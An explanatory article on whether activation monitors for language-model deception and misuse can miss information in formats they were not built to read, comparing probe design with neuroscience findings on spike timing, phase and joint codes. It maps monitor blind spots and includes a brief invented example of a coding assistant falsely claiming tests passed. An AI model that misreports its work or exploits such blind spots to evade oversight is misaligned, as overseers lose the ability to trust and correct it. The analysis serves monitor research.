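# Can activation monitors miss information held in a form they were not built to read?

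## What does an activation monitor read, and what does it assume?

An activation monitor is a program that reads a language model's internal numbers while the model runs and raises a flag when it finds a given signal, such as deception or a request for help with a cyberattack. A text monitor, usually a second language model, instead reads the first model's input and output, which requires an extra model call each time. An activation monitor reuses numbers the monitored model has already computed, so it can score every token (a word or piece of a word) with very little extra computation. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes an activation monitor with about 350,000 adjustable numbers, compared with many billions in a large language model. When set to flag at most 5% of a set of harmless sessions, it caught 93.1% of harmful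 passages, while a text monitor caught 72.7%. Google DeepMind runs monitors of the same family on its Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026).

Activation monitors are new, and *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques "poorly understood". A monitor may detect only the kind of signal its builders designed it to find, and miss the same information held in another form. Similarly, neuroscientists who counted nerve impulses overlooked information in the timing of those impulses.

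### From tokens to activations

A language model first cuts text into tokens and replaces each token with a list of numbers, often thousands of them. The list then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. The list as it stands at one layer, for one token, is an activation, written h. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, give the step for the standard design, the transformer. Leaving out a rescaling, it is:

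h after the layer = h before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes three shorter lists from every activation: a query, a key and a value. To process the current token, the head multiplies that token's query entry by entry with the key of each token so far and adds up the products, which gives one number per token. It turns these numbers into weights that sum to one, uses them to take a weighted average of the tokens' values, and adds the result to the current token's activation. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. It expands the token's activation into a longer list, applies a nonlinear function to every entry and shrinks the list again.

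The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the software stores them in memory in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them.

Whoever runs a model can record the activations at every layer, the attention weights, the units inside each MLP, and the contents of the cache. In a model with 40 layers and 5,000 numbers per activation, the activations alone come to 200,000 numbers per token. Monitors use a small part of this data. Kramár and colleagues read one layer from the middle of the model, and Alfano and colleagues read a selection of layers. Neither monitor uses the attention weights or the cache.

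### Building a linear probe

A decoder is any procedure that estimates a piece of information from activations. The simplest decoder in common use is the linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and compares it with a threshold.

Suppose an engineer wants a probe for deception. The first job is to collect examples with labels, say a thousand messages, half honest and half deceptive. The engineer runs each one through the model and saves the activations from one layer. A computer then searches for a list of weights w and a single number b, the bias, such that the score

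s = w·h + b

comes out high on deceptive examples and low on honest ones. (The product w·h means w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … through the whole list.) The search minimises a penalty that grows the more confidently a score points to the wrong label. A message has many tokens and therefore many scores, so the engineer also needs a rule for combining them into one. Last comes the threshold, which the engineer sets on examples held back from the fitting.

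In an example with invented numbers, activations have only three entries, and fitting has produced w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1. A coding assistant whose tests have just failed writes "All tests have passed".

| Token | Activation h | Score w·h + b |
|---|---|---|
| All | (0.2, 0.4, 0.0) | −1.0 |
| tests | (0.5, 0.5, 1.0) | 0.0 |
| have | (0.4, 0.8, 0.0) | −1.0 |
| passed | (1.6, 0.2, 0.0) | 2.0 |

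For the last token, the sum is 2 × 1.6 − 1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 − 1 = 2. With a threshold of 1, a monitor that averages the four scores gets 0 and raises no flag, while a monitor that takes the maximum gets 2 and raises one. A running average that gives half its weight to the newest score peaks at about 0.7, just below the threshold. In practice an engineer would tune a separate threshold for each rule, but the rules would still differ in what they catch.

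At a given threshold, a monitor has a true positive rate, the share of deceptive messages it flags, and a false positive rate, the share of honest messages it flags. A monitor that flags 80 of 100 deceptive messages and 50 of 1,000 honest ones has rates of 80% and 5%. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, sometimes very unevenly. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour by AI agents, a linear probe for falsification caught 56.8% of positive cases at a false positive rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at a false positive rate of 1%.

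Papers often report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, which doesn't depend on a threshold. The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports an even wider gap between AUROC and detection at a fixed threshold. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 but detected none of 38 positive cases at a threshold set beforehand to allow a 5% false-alarm rate, though Gao had wanted at least 40 cases before drawing conclusions. False alarms also become more likely over a long task. If a monitor with a 5% false positive rate checks ten steps of harmless work, and the checks are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Operators therefore have reason to set thresholds high, which can make a monitor miss a case even when it reads the signal well.

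### What the recipe takes for granted

Every step above was also a bet about where the information sits and what it looks like.

How well an activation monitor works depends partly on which layer it reads. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) reports that deception probes performed close to chance in the early layers, best in the middle and slightly worse towards the end. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects similar results for sentiment, political leaning and other features. Researchers don't yet know why the middle layers work best. But because results vary by layer, a probe's failure on an early layer is only weak evidence that the model as a whole lacks the information.

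The choice of tokens also matters because averaging over all the tokens in a very long document dilutes the signal from a single harmful sentence to almost nothing. Kramár and colleagues therefore used rules that take the highest-scoring token or short stretch of tokens. They also found that probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones, which suggests a wider assumption that the text a probe is used on resembles the text it was trained on.

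The assumption that seems easiest to overlook is that a probe's labels match the model's own categories. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a model that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the researchers changed the labels to "mine or yours", from the viewpoint of the player about to move, accuracy on the same model rose to 99% at the fourth layer. From the first result alone, one could easily have concluded that the model kept no clear record of the board, or kept it in some nonlinear form. As Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*, someone has to define the property a probe looks for in advance, and that person's categories may differ from the model's, some of which may have no human name.

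A linear probe also assumes a linear format. The idea behind it is that an activation is a sum of fixed directions, one per feature (a property of the input or of the model's state), each scaled by that feature's value:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …

Here each φ is a direction and each α says how strongly the feature is present. If that holds, measuring h along the right direction recovers the feature, at least roughly, and a linear probe is the right tool. Barez and colleagues consider this assumption a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others. Lee and colleagues go further and argue that the claim has no clear meaning unless it specifies the model, layer, feature and data. The monitor that Alfano and colleagues built does not rely on this assumption. It passes activations through a nonlinear step and then a small network with a memory of earlier tokens, so it can detect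 patterns that no single weighted sum captures. It still depends on labels and on the layers its builders chose.

Finally, the weights w fit one particular model, and companies often update their models. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested old probes on updated models. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision, did little harm. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, often made the probes unreliable. Probes for personal data degraded most, while probes for refusal held up comparatively well. In every case that needed repair, Duan fixed the problem by realigning the new activations with the old ones, without any new labels. This suggests the information was still in the activations but had shifted to where the old weights no longer detected it.

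### Doing without labels

With a sparse autoencoder, nobody has to specify beforehand what to look for. This network approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The set usually has several times more directions than an activation has dimensions, because models seem to store more features than dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Training minimizes the squared difference between the activation and its reconstruction, plus a penalty on the total size of the coefficients that drives most of them to zero. Afterwards, a person or another language model reads the passages on which a direction is most active and labels it, for example as "words of praise" or "security flaws in code".

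A standard sparse autoencoder still makes most of the other assumptions. It covers one location in one model and assumes that activations are sums of directions. Human categories return when people name those directions. The directions can also be unreliable detectors. Barez and colleagues describe a direction for words that start with S that fails to respond to "short", because a more specific direction for that word responds instead. Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points can also learn substantially different sets of directions. Finding nothing suspicious in one autoencoder's directions is therefore weak evidence that the activations contain nothing suspicious.

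### Present, readable and used

When a probe fails, saying that the model does not "have" the information could mean that the information is absent from the activation, that the probe cannot read it, or that the model does not use it.

The information present in an activation can be measured in bits. One bit is enough information to settle a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. If half of all messages are deceptive, an activation that fully determines whether its message is deceptive contains one bit about deception. A probe that classifies nine in ten messages correctly, with its errors spread evenly between deceptive and honest messages, recovers about half a bit. The activation must therefore contain at least that much, and it may contain up to one bit.

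Finding that information is present in an activation shows little on its own. A fixed calculation turns the input into the activation, so, as Gao notes, the activation can't hold any information that the full input lacks. The layers can, however, make information easier to extract. *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* gives a biological example. A powerful enough decoder could sort images into categories from recordings of the retina, since everything the eye sees passes through it, but that would not mean that the retina's main job is sorting images.

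Whether information in an activation can be read always depends on the decoder. Suppose two numbers in an activation can each be +1 or −1, and a feature is present exactly when their signs match. If all four combinations are equally likely, the two numbers together carry one full bit of information about the feature, but a weighted sum with a threshold can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. The colour of an Othello stone has the same structure because it depends jointly on whether the stone belongs to the player about to move and on whose turn it is. This would explain why probes did so much worse on colour than on ownership.

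A more flexible decoder could handle the matching signs, but it might compute the answer itself instead of finding it in the activations. Hewitt and Liang, whose experiments Belinkov reviews, tested for this by giving probes random labels, which a probe can learn only by memorising. The gap in accuracy between real and random labels tended to be wide for linear probes and narrow for nonlinear ones, so a nonlinear probe's high accuracy may be due more to the probe than to the model. A monitor made more powerful so that it can read more formats could have the same problem.

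To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to interfere with that information. Elazar and colleagues, also covered in Belinkov's review, removed from the activations whatever linear probes could read about properties such as a word's part of speech, then measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. Removing some properties that probes had read very well made little difference. But Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged behaviour does not prove that the model wasn't using a property, because the model may have a spare copy of the information or another route to the same answer.

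Neuroscientists know this distinction well. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* bases it on who receives the information. An experimenter can decode potential information from a brain scan, but it becomes actual information only if the rest of the cortex uses it.

A monitor that works can ignore most of this, because an alarm needs a readable signal that accompanies the bad behaviour, and it matters less whether the model uses that exact signal. The worrying case is information that the model uses but the monitor's decoder cannot read. The history of neuroscience is relevant to whether this can happen, whether it does happen, and how anyone would notice.

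Researchers who record from brains have long faced a similar problem. Nobody designed the brain to be legible, and their decoders assume a format for the information in it. A common assumption was the rate code, in which the number of spikes (brief electrical pulses) that a neuron fires in a time window carries the information. Later experiments also found information in the timing of spikes, in their position within the cycle of a background rhythm, and in the joint activity of many neurons. Linear decoders, which compute weighted sums of neural activity, have also failed. According to *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices*, they stop working when irrelevant variation in a stimulus removes any trace of the relevant part from neurons' average responses.

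The parallel is weak in one respect. Neuroscientists usually record from a small sample of neurons, so they may miss something because no electrode was in the right place. The operator of a language model can record every number the model computes. If a monitor misses information, the cause must therefore be which numbers it reads, how it decodes them or where its threshold is set.

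## How did decoders based on firing rate miss timing and phase?

A spike is an all-or-nothing jump in the voltage across a neuron's membrane that lasts about a millisecond. Spikes from a given neuron look much alike, so their size carries almost no information to the receiving cells, but the number and timing of spikes vary. A recording from one neuron can therefore be reduced to a spike train, which is a list of spike times, such as 12, 31, 33 and 90 milliseconds after a picture appeared.

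The simplest way to read a list of spike times is to count the spikes. In the 1920s Edgar Adrian, a physiologist in Cambridge, began recording from single nerve fibres. In 1926 he and Yngve Zotterman hung weights from a frog's muscle and found that a heavier weight made the muscle's stretch-sensing fibre fire faster, while the individual spikes stayed the same size. The rate code comes from this work, and for the next fifty years most researchers treated the number of spikes in a window of up to about a second as the basic unit of neural signalling. According to *Computing Complex Visual Features with Retinal Spike Times*, the vast majority of recording and modelling studies have described neural activity mainly by its mean firing rate.

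Researchers had good reasons to count spikes. Neurons in the cortex are noisy, so the same picture shown twice produces two different spike trains, and counting over a long window averages out some of that noise. Counts also need far less data. If a researcher splits a response into eight time bins and each bin can hold zero to three spikes, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 possible patterns but only 25 possible totals. Kayser, Ince and Panzeri (2012), in *Analysis of Slow (Theta) Oscillations as a Potential Temporal Reference Frame*, had 30 to 50 repeats of each stimulus, which they describe as typical.

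Some researchers also argued on statistical grounds that spike timing carries no information beyond the firing rate. Spike trains in the cortex look roughly like a Poisson process, in which spikes occur randomly and independently of one another given the rate at each moment, so they reasoned that the rate describes the spike train almost completely. But the rate in a Poisson process can change from one millisecond to the next. If it peaks in the first ten milliseconds after one stimulus and in the next ten milliseconds after another, the spike times distinguish the two stimuli, even though each spike is random.

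### A count that carries nothing

A decoder based on firing rate can lose all the information about which stimulus occurred, as a hypothetical example shows. A neuron fires against a background rhythm, and two equally likely stimuli, A and B, each evoke four spikes per cycle.

| Stimulus | Spikes in first half of cycle | Spikes in second half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 4 |

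The information that a response R carries about the stimulus S is the uncertainty before seeing the response minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

I(S; R) = H(S) − H(S | R)

With two equally likely stimuli, H(S) is 1 bit. Learning that the total was four leaves both stimuli equally likely, so H(S | R) is also 1 bit and the count carries 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Learning which half of the cycle held the spikes identifies the stimulus, so the conditional entropy is 0 and the phase carries 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

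No decoder, however flexible, can tell A from B using the total. A very simple decoder can do it with the two half-cycle counts by subtracting the second from the first, which gives +4 for A and −4 for B. In the earlier example of two numbers with matching signs, a linear probe received all the information it needed but could not combine it properly. Here subtraction would be enough, but the two counts are added together before the decoder receives them.

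Whether a code is a rate code or a timing code depends partly on the length of the window. An experimenter who counts spikes over half a cycle would see the "rate" jump between four and zero, and could call this a rate code. But the experimenter would also need to know when each cycle starts, because over many cycles the trains for A and B are identical except for a shift of half a cycle. Distinguishing them requires a reference signal. This is a background rhythm in a phase code, and the moment the stimulus appeared in a code based on latency, the delay before the first spike.

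### Place cells and the theta rhythm

The best-studied real case comes from the hippocampus, a brain region that rats need to remember where things are. Many of its neurons are place cells, which each fire mainly while the rat is in one area, called the cell's place field. While the rat walks, the voltage in the hippocampus rises and falls about eight times a second, a rhythm called theta.

In 1993 John O'Keefe and Michael Recce reported that the spikes of place cells shift through the theta cycle as a rat moves. According to Drieu and Zugaro's *Hippocampal Sequences During Exploration* (2019), a place cell fires late in the cycle when the rat enters the cell's field, then a little earlier in each following cycle, usually shifting by about half a cycle in a single crossing. The shift is faster when the rat runs faster, so phase reflects how far the rat has come, whatever its speed. Researchers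 call this phase precession, and have since found it in several other regions of the rodent brain and in the human hippocampus.

A place cell's firing rate rises until the rat reaches the middle of the field and then falls, so the same intermediate rate can occur at two positions, one on the way in and one on the way out. The theta phase of the cell's spikes can distinguish the two positions because it shifts in the same direction throughout the crossing. A spike count over one second loses the phase because it combines spikes from about eight theta cycles.

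It was less clear whether phase carried information that firing rate did not. If a strongly driven cell fires earlier in the cycle, phase could just reflect firing rate. *Asymmetry of the temporal code for space by hippocampal place cells* (Souza and Tort, 2017) reviews the dispute. Harris and colleagues found that changes in rate predicted changes in phase. In 2003, Huxter and colleagues found that phase followed the animal's position more closely than it followed firing rate, and proposed that rate and phase were independent codes. A place cell can fire more on a fast run than on a slow one and still pass through the same phases. Cei and colleagues later found some support for both views, since phase varied with rate at a fixed position and with position at a fixed rate.

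Souza and Tort then found a part of the phase signal that earlier researchers had missed, even though they were looking for a phase code, because they used firing rate to choose where to look. Researchers usually define a place field as the stretch where a cell's firing rate passes some threshold, and few spikes occur outside it. Souza and Tort rescaled data from 1,071 place fields in three rats so that positions with few spikes counted as much as positions with many. The spikes began to gather near the peak of theta well before the rat reached the field, when the firing rate had barely changed. Measured at half-maximum, the region where spikes kept to a preferred phase was 1.56 place-field lengths wide, compared with 0.53 for the region of raised firing. The early gathering only shows up after pooling many runs or many cells, so a single cell doesn't signal it on a single run.

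The rate and phase codes do seem to share some mechanisms. *The generation of a neuronal phase code for space* (Stark and Sloin, 2024) describes an experiment that used light to make hippocampal cells in mice fire at arbitrary places on a track. The light was not timed to theta, but spikes still precessed in 105 (37%) of the 286 artificial place fields it produced. In those fields, the cells had turned an imposed firing rate into a phase code. The same stimulation in the posterior parietal cortex produced artificial fields without precession. Phase may therefore often originate in the same input that sets the rate, but it can still help in decoding position because it distinguishes entering the field from leaving it.

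### How much phase improves a guess about position

Jensen and Lisman (2000), in *Position Reconstruction From an Ensemble of Hippocampal Place Cells*, measured what phase was worth. They used recordings of 38 place cells in a rat that ran 20 laps of a triangular track, 204 centimetres around. From the first ten laps they worked out f_i(x), the average firing rate of each cell i at each of 150 positions x. For every 150-millisecond window in the last ten laps they counted the spikes of each cell, n_i, and guessed the position at which this sum was largest:

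n₁f₁(x) + n₂f₂(x) + … + n₃₈f₃₈(x)

To add phase, they divided each theta cycle into seven parts and counted each cell's spikes separately in each part. This turned the 38 counts into 266, and the rest of the procedure stayed the same. They also tried a Bayesian decoder with six phase bins, which calculates how probable the observed counts would be at each position and accounts for where the rat tends to spend its time. For the comparison without phase, they gave the spikes random phases so that this decoder still received the same number of inputs.

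Two earlier groups that used similar methods had doubts about phase. One of them, Zhang and colleagues, had noted that position estimates were best with windows much longer than a theta cycle, too long to preserve phase. Jensen and Lisman traced this to windows in which the recorded cells had fired few spikes or none. In those windows, the Bayesian decoder defaulted to the places where the rat spent most time, the food stands, and was often far off. When they excluded windows with few spikes, windows of about 100 milliseconds worked as well as long ones.

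The average errors, in centimetres, were as follows.

| Data included | Windows | Template decoder, rate only | Template decoder, with phase | Bayesian decoder, rate only | Bayesian decoder, with phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,332 | 12.6 | 12.2 | 15.4 | 14.4 |
| More than 9 spikes | 848 | 7.8 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| More than 9 spikes, away from food stands | 498 | 7.6 | 5.3 | 4.3 | 3.0 |

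Jensen and Lisman report a 43% improvement for the bottom row, but they calculate it by dividing the reduction in error by the smaller error, the one with phase. Adding phase reduced the rate-only error by about 30%. On all the data, the improvement was only 3 to 7%, even by their method.

Which row matters most depends on the purpose. Both decoders were tested on the same windows, so leaving some out did not by itself favour phase, but the large gain applies to just 15% of the data from one rat. However, 38 cells are a tiny sample of roughly a hundred thousand. The rest of the brain presumably receives spikes from many more of them and would seldom get an empty window, so the bottom row is a better guide to what information the hippocampus can provide. An experimenter who ran the test only on all the data could reasonably, but wrongly, have given up on phase.

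### Phase in the visual and auditory cortex

Phase also adds information in parts of the brain that handle sight and sound. The rhythm there comes from the local field potential, the slow voltage changes an electrode picks up from the surrounding tissue. Montemurro and colleagues in 2008, and Kayser, Montemurro and others in 2009, measured the phase of this rhythm at each spike while macaque monkeys watched films or listened to natural sounds. According to the summary by Siadatnejad, Panzeri and colleagues (2011) in *Does the information in the phase of low frequency LFP reflect…*, adding phase gave 55% more information about the stimulus than the firing rate alone in the primary visual cortex, and over 100% more in the primary auditory cortex.

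Siadatnejad and colleagues also tested where the extra information comes from. They built an artificial field potential using only recorded spikes from the visual cortex, which they smoothed over time and summed across neighbouring neurons. The phase of this artificial signal gave the same gain as the phase of the real one. The rhythm may therefore largely reflect the recent spikes of nearby neurons, so a spike's phase would show when a neuron fired relative to its neighbours.

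Kayser and colleagues turned the question into a guessing game. They took ten random moments from a film, each 160 milliseconds long, and asked a decoder to work out from the spikes of one neuron in the visual cortex which moment the monkey had been watching. Guessing at random would be right 10% of the time. They gave the decoder one of three descriptions of the response:

- the total number of spikes;
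- the number of spikes in each of eight phase bins of a slow rhythm (2 to 6 cycles per second);
- the number of spikes in each of eight equal time bins, measured from the stimulus by the laboratory's clock.

Averaged over 37 neurons, decoding accuracy was 17.9% with the total spike count, 23.6% with the phase bins and 24.8% with the time bins. For 40 neurons in the auditory cortex, the figures were 14.8%, 20.4% and 23.6%. These accuracies are low because each decoder uses only about a sixth of a second of activity from a single neuron. Still, phase improved accuracy in both regions and with every decoding method tested.

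The time bins did best, but they relied on a laboratory clock, which the brain does not have. To imitate the lack of a clock, Kayser and colleagues shifted the trials against each other by random amounts over a range of 80 milliseconds. In the visual cortex, the time bins then fell to 20.5%, while the phase bins did better at 22.4%. Slow rhythms tend to synchronize with a changing film or sound, so their phase can serve as a clock. In this experiment, phase mostly carried the same information as spike timing, which is why a decoder with both kinds of bins did only about 6% better than one with the better kind alone.

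The gain in the auditory cortex was largest with rhythms of 2 to 6 cycles per second and had almost disappeared at 26 to 30. Someone who suspected a phase code but tested only the faster rhythms would have found very little.

### The first spike from the retina

A timing code can work without a rhythm. In *Rapid Neural Coding in the Retina with Relative Spike Latencies*, Gollisch and Meister (2008) flashed striped patterns onto a salamander's isolated retina and recorded from its ganglion cells, the neurons that send signals from the eye to the brain. Each of the eight patterns had its stripes in a different position, so identifying the pattern takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

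Some types of ganglion cell fired almost the same number of spikes for all eight patterns, but their first spike came up to 40 milliseconds earlier for some patterns than for others. The timing of that spike varied by only 3 to 5 milliseconds across repeats of the same pattern. The latency of one cell's first spike carried up to 2 bits on a single trial, enough to narrow eight patterns down to two. The spike count carried considerably less for most of the recorded cells, though some types did signal the pattern through their counts.

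Gollisch and Meister could also explain why the count stayed flat. These cells receive input through two pathways, one that responds to light getting brighter and one that responds to it getting darker. Any new pattern brightens some spots and darkens others, so it always triggers a burst. The brightening pathway is about 30 milliseconds slower, so the mix of light and dark in the cell's patch of the image sets the time of the first spike. When they blocked the brightening pathway with a drug, the fast cells of this kind stopped responding to about half of the patterns, as this explanation predicts.

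To interpret a latency, a decoder needs to know when the pattern appeared. The brain might get that time from its own commands to move the eyes, or it could avoid needing it by comparing when two cells first fire. In some pairs, the difference between first-spike times carried more than 2 bits, more than any single latency did. The two cells tended to fire early or late together, so taking the difference cancelled much of this shared jitter. A change in contrast also delayed both cells by similar amounts, so the difference barely changed.

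They then flashed a photograph in many positions, so that one cell's responses could represent those of a whole sheet of identical cells. Plotting the latencies as shades of grey gave a fairly faithful copy of the photograph. The spike counts gave a blurrier, noisier picture that was brightest near edges, so they also carried information, but about a somewhat different aspect of the image.

How far this extends beyond salamanders is uncertain. Portelli, Barrett and colleagues (2016), in *Rank Order Coding*, repeated the test with hundreds of cells in the mouse retina and found no such signal in the differences in latency between pairs of cells, perhaps because mouse cells fire so much spontaneously that the first spike caused by the pattern is hard to pick out. The order in which the whole population fired did vary with the pattern. Taylor, Zenke and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal prediction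 captures retinal spiking responses across animal species*, trained a network of simulated spiking neurons to predict natural films about a tenth of a second ahead while using little energy. The network developed latency coding like the retina's without being explicitly trained to, which suggests that such a code can arise from quite general pressures.

### Whether the animal uses it

These results show what an experimenter can decode, but the animal may not use that information. Stark and Sloin write that nobody yet knows whether the brain directly uses either the firing rate or the phase of place cells to drive behaviour. One way to investigate this is to record neurons while an animal performs a task and see which code varies with its performance.

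Dong, Qin and colleagues (2011), in *Neural Responses in the Primary Auditory Cortex of Freely Behaving Cats*, trained seven cats to lick a pipe when they heard 200 clicks per second and to hold back when they heard 12.5, then tested the rates in between. The cats usually licked at 50 clicks per second or more and usually held back at 25 or 16.7.

Many neurons in the auditory cortex fired in step with the slow clicks. An ideal observer who saw their spikes at a resolution of 10 to 40 milliseconds could distinguish a click rate of 12.5 from every other rate, including 16.7. An observer who saw only the average firing rate did well at 50 and above but badly at 16.7 and 25, and the cats performed very similarly. Spike timing carried enough information for nearly perfect performance, but the cats behaved as if they were using the firing rate. Dong and colleagues cite a similar result by Lemus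 and colleagues in monkeys that compared slow, fluttering sounds.

This is the clearest case here of a precise timing signal that an animal seems to ignore, but it has two weaknesses. The cats learned the task on the two extreme rates, so holding back at 16.7 may partly reflect where they drew the line between slow and fast rather than what they could hear. Also, although the firing rate in the auditory cortex matched the cats' average performance, neither it nor the timing differed between trials where a cat licked and trials where it held back at the same click rate.

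In *Spike timing in rat somatosensory cortex contributes to behavior*, Mazzoni, Zuo and colleagues (2013) recorded from rats that judged textures with their whiskers. Spike times carried over 60% more information about the texture than spike counts did. The researchers reasoned that a code that guides the rat's choice should be less informative on trials the rat gets wrong. Including error trials cut the information in spike times by 30% and in spike counts by about 15%. Timing was therefore more closely linked to correct choices, though a lapse of attention could disrupt both the timing and the choice without one causing the other.

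Nirenberg describes a different kind of test, which can rule a code out altogether. The experimenter records the same cells the animal uses, for as long as the animal uses them, and decodes them under that code with a method at least as good as the animal's own. The result is an upper bound on how well any animal relying on that code could do. If the real animal does better, it must be using something else. The retina is one of the few places where this test is feasible, because everything the brain learns from the eye passes through the ganglion cells.

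Jacobs and colleagues (2009), in *Ruling out and ruling in neural codes*, ran this test on mice. They recorded from all the retinal output cells that an animal uses for a visual task and decoded the responses optimally. Decoding spike counts alone gave worse performance than the animal's, so the mouse must have been using finer detail in the spike trains. A correlation between a code and behaviour can have many causes, but I see no similar way to explain away this result, because a code that cannot support the behaviour cannot fully explain it.

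Showing that a spike count could be enough to explain an ability proves less than showing that it could not. *Auditory Frequency and Intensity Discrimination Explained Using a Cortical Population Rate Code* (Micheyl, Schrater and Oxenham, 2013) examines human pitch perception, one of the strongest cases for timing. Trained listeners can only just tell a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 1,001.68. Fibres in the auditory nerve time their spikes more than precisely enough to explain this, and many researchers concluded that pitch depends on timing and loudness on rate. But neurons in the auditory cortex can synchronize their spikes only with sounds up to a few hundred cycles per second.

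Micheyl and colleagues simulated 1,700 cortical neurons, with tuning and shared noise like those measured in primates, and used only their firing rates. The best single neuron could tell the two tones apart 53% of the time, barely above chance. The best possible decoder of all 1,700 reached 76%, the level that defines the human threshold. The same neurons and code also accounted for the smallest difference in loudness that people can hear. Pooling doesn't average out shared noise, so the decoder needed 850 neurons per octave instead of the 300 that would have been enough with independent noise.

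The simulation shows that listeners could rely on firing rates in the cortex, but it doesn't show that they do. It also suggests that a signal carried by precise timing in the nerve can become a pattern of firing rates across the cortex. A researcher who counted spikes might then miss the signal in the nerve but find it in the cortex. These experiments don't show that the brain always uses timing or that it always ignores it. The mouse retina provides the strongest evidence that spike counts can leave out information an animal needs.

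### Lost before the decoding began

The electrodes had picked up the missing information in these cases. Jensen and Lisman worked on recordings that Skaggs and colleagues had made for a study published in 1996, and the spike times were there all along. The loss came when researchers turned a spike train T into a count N. Like an activation and the input behind it, the count can't hold more than what it was calculated from:

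I(S; N) ≤ I(S; T)

The two sides are equal only if the spike count N preserves all the information about the stimulus in the spike train. Otherwise, no decoder of N can recover the lost information.

Fairly simple decoders were enough once researchers kept the timing in the data. Jensen and Lisman's template method, which scores each position with a weighted sum, improved when they split the spike counts by phase. Kayser and colleagues compared several decoding methods and found that simple ones, such as picking the stimulus with the nearest average response, did slightly better than more flexible ones on data sets the size of theirs.

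To look for phase in existing data, researchers needed the original spike times and a recording of the rhythm made at the same time. A spike count includes neither, so a laboratory that had saved only the number of spikes per trial would have had to repeat the experiment.

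## How did decoders miss joint activity and silent memories?

A spike count discards the timing of the spikes within one neuron's response. Information can also lie in the relation between two neurons' responses, with neither response carrying any of it alone.

In a simple example, two neurons, X and Y, each fire once or stay quiet on every trial. Stimuli A and B are equally likely. When A appears, both neurons fire on half of the trials and both stay quiet on the other half. When B appears, only X fires on half of the trials and only Y fires on the other half.

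| X | Y | Chance when A appears | Chance when B appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| quiet | quiet | 1/2 | 0 |
| quiet | fires | 0 | 1/2 |
| fires | quiet | 0 | 1/2 |
| fires | fires | 1/2 | 0 |

Neurons X and Y each fire on half of the trials whichever stimulus appears, so either response alone leaves A and B equally likely and carries 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Together, the two responses identify the stimulus every time, so the pair carries 1 − 0 = 1 bit. An experimenter who records X on Monday and Y on Tuesday can't recover that bit, because it depends on what both neurons did on the same trial.

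Even with both neurons recorded at once, a linear decoder fails, as it did with the two matching signs. If x is 1 when X fires and 0 when it doesn't, and y is defined the same way for Y, the decoder's score is w₁x + w₂y + b. The two patterns for A score b and w₁ + w₂ + b, and the two patterns for B score w₁ + b and w₂ + b. Both pairs add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, so no threshold can have both A scores on one side and both B scores on the other. A linear decoder can separate A from B if it also receives the activity, z, of a third neuron that fires only when X and Y both do, because x + y − 2z equals 0 on every A trial and 1 on every B trial.

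Averaging over trials also loses the signal. The total x + y averages 1 for both stimuli, but on single trials it is always 1 for B and either 0 or 2 for A, so the stimuli differ only in how much the total varies.

### Coordinated timing in the auditory cortex

deCharms and Merzenich (1996), in *Primary cortical representation of sounds by the coordination of action-potential timing*, reported a real signal that depends on pairs of neurons. The work also forms a chapter of a doctoral thesis, deCharms (1998), *Neural substrates of the perceptual awareness of sound in the cerebral cortex*. Anaesthetized animals heard long tones while electrodes recorded pairs of neurons in the primary auditory cortex. The relative timing of the two neurons' spikes followed the course of the tone even when the average firing rates of the individual neurons did not. It also depended on which tone was playing.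 From the average rates alone, an experimenter could have concluded that these neurons had stopped signalling a tone that was still on.

The thesis also notes that if spikes are timed to events inside the brain instead of to the stimulus, their pattern starts at a different moment on each trial, so averaging over trials wipes it out. Comparing two neurons within each trial avoids this, because each neuron's spikes can be timed relative to the other's. The experiment couldn't show that an animal uses such a signal, since these animals were unconscious and had no task.

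### Mixed responses in the prefrontal cortex

Analyzing one neuron at a time can miss information even when neurons don't coordinate on single trials. In the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain important for planning and short-term memory, many neurons respond to combinations of things, such as a particular object during a particular task. This is called mixed selectivity, a term that *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues, 2022) traces to work by Rigotti and colleagues.

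That work used recordings of 237 neurons from two monkeys that had to remember two objects and their order. In a recognition task, the monkeys then watched a second sequence and released a bar if it matched the first. In a recall task, they saw three objects on a screen and looked at the two remembered ones in the right order. The four possible first objects, three remaining second objects and two tasks gave 24 conditions.

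Researchers conventionally test whether a neuron signals the task by averaging its responses over all the objects in each task and comparing the two averages. In an invented example, a neuron fires 20 spikes per second for object C and 10 for object D during recognition, then 10 for C and 20 for D during recall. Its average is 15 in both tasks, so the conventional test shows no difference. But if you know which object the monkey saw, you can tell the task from this neuron's firing rate, and a decoder can get the object from other neurons.

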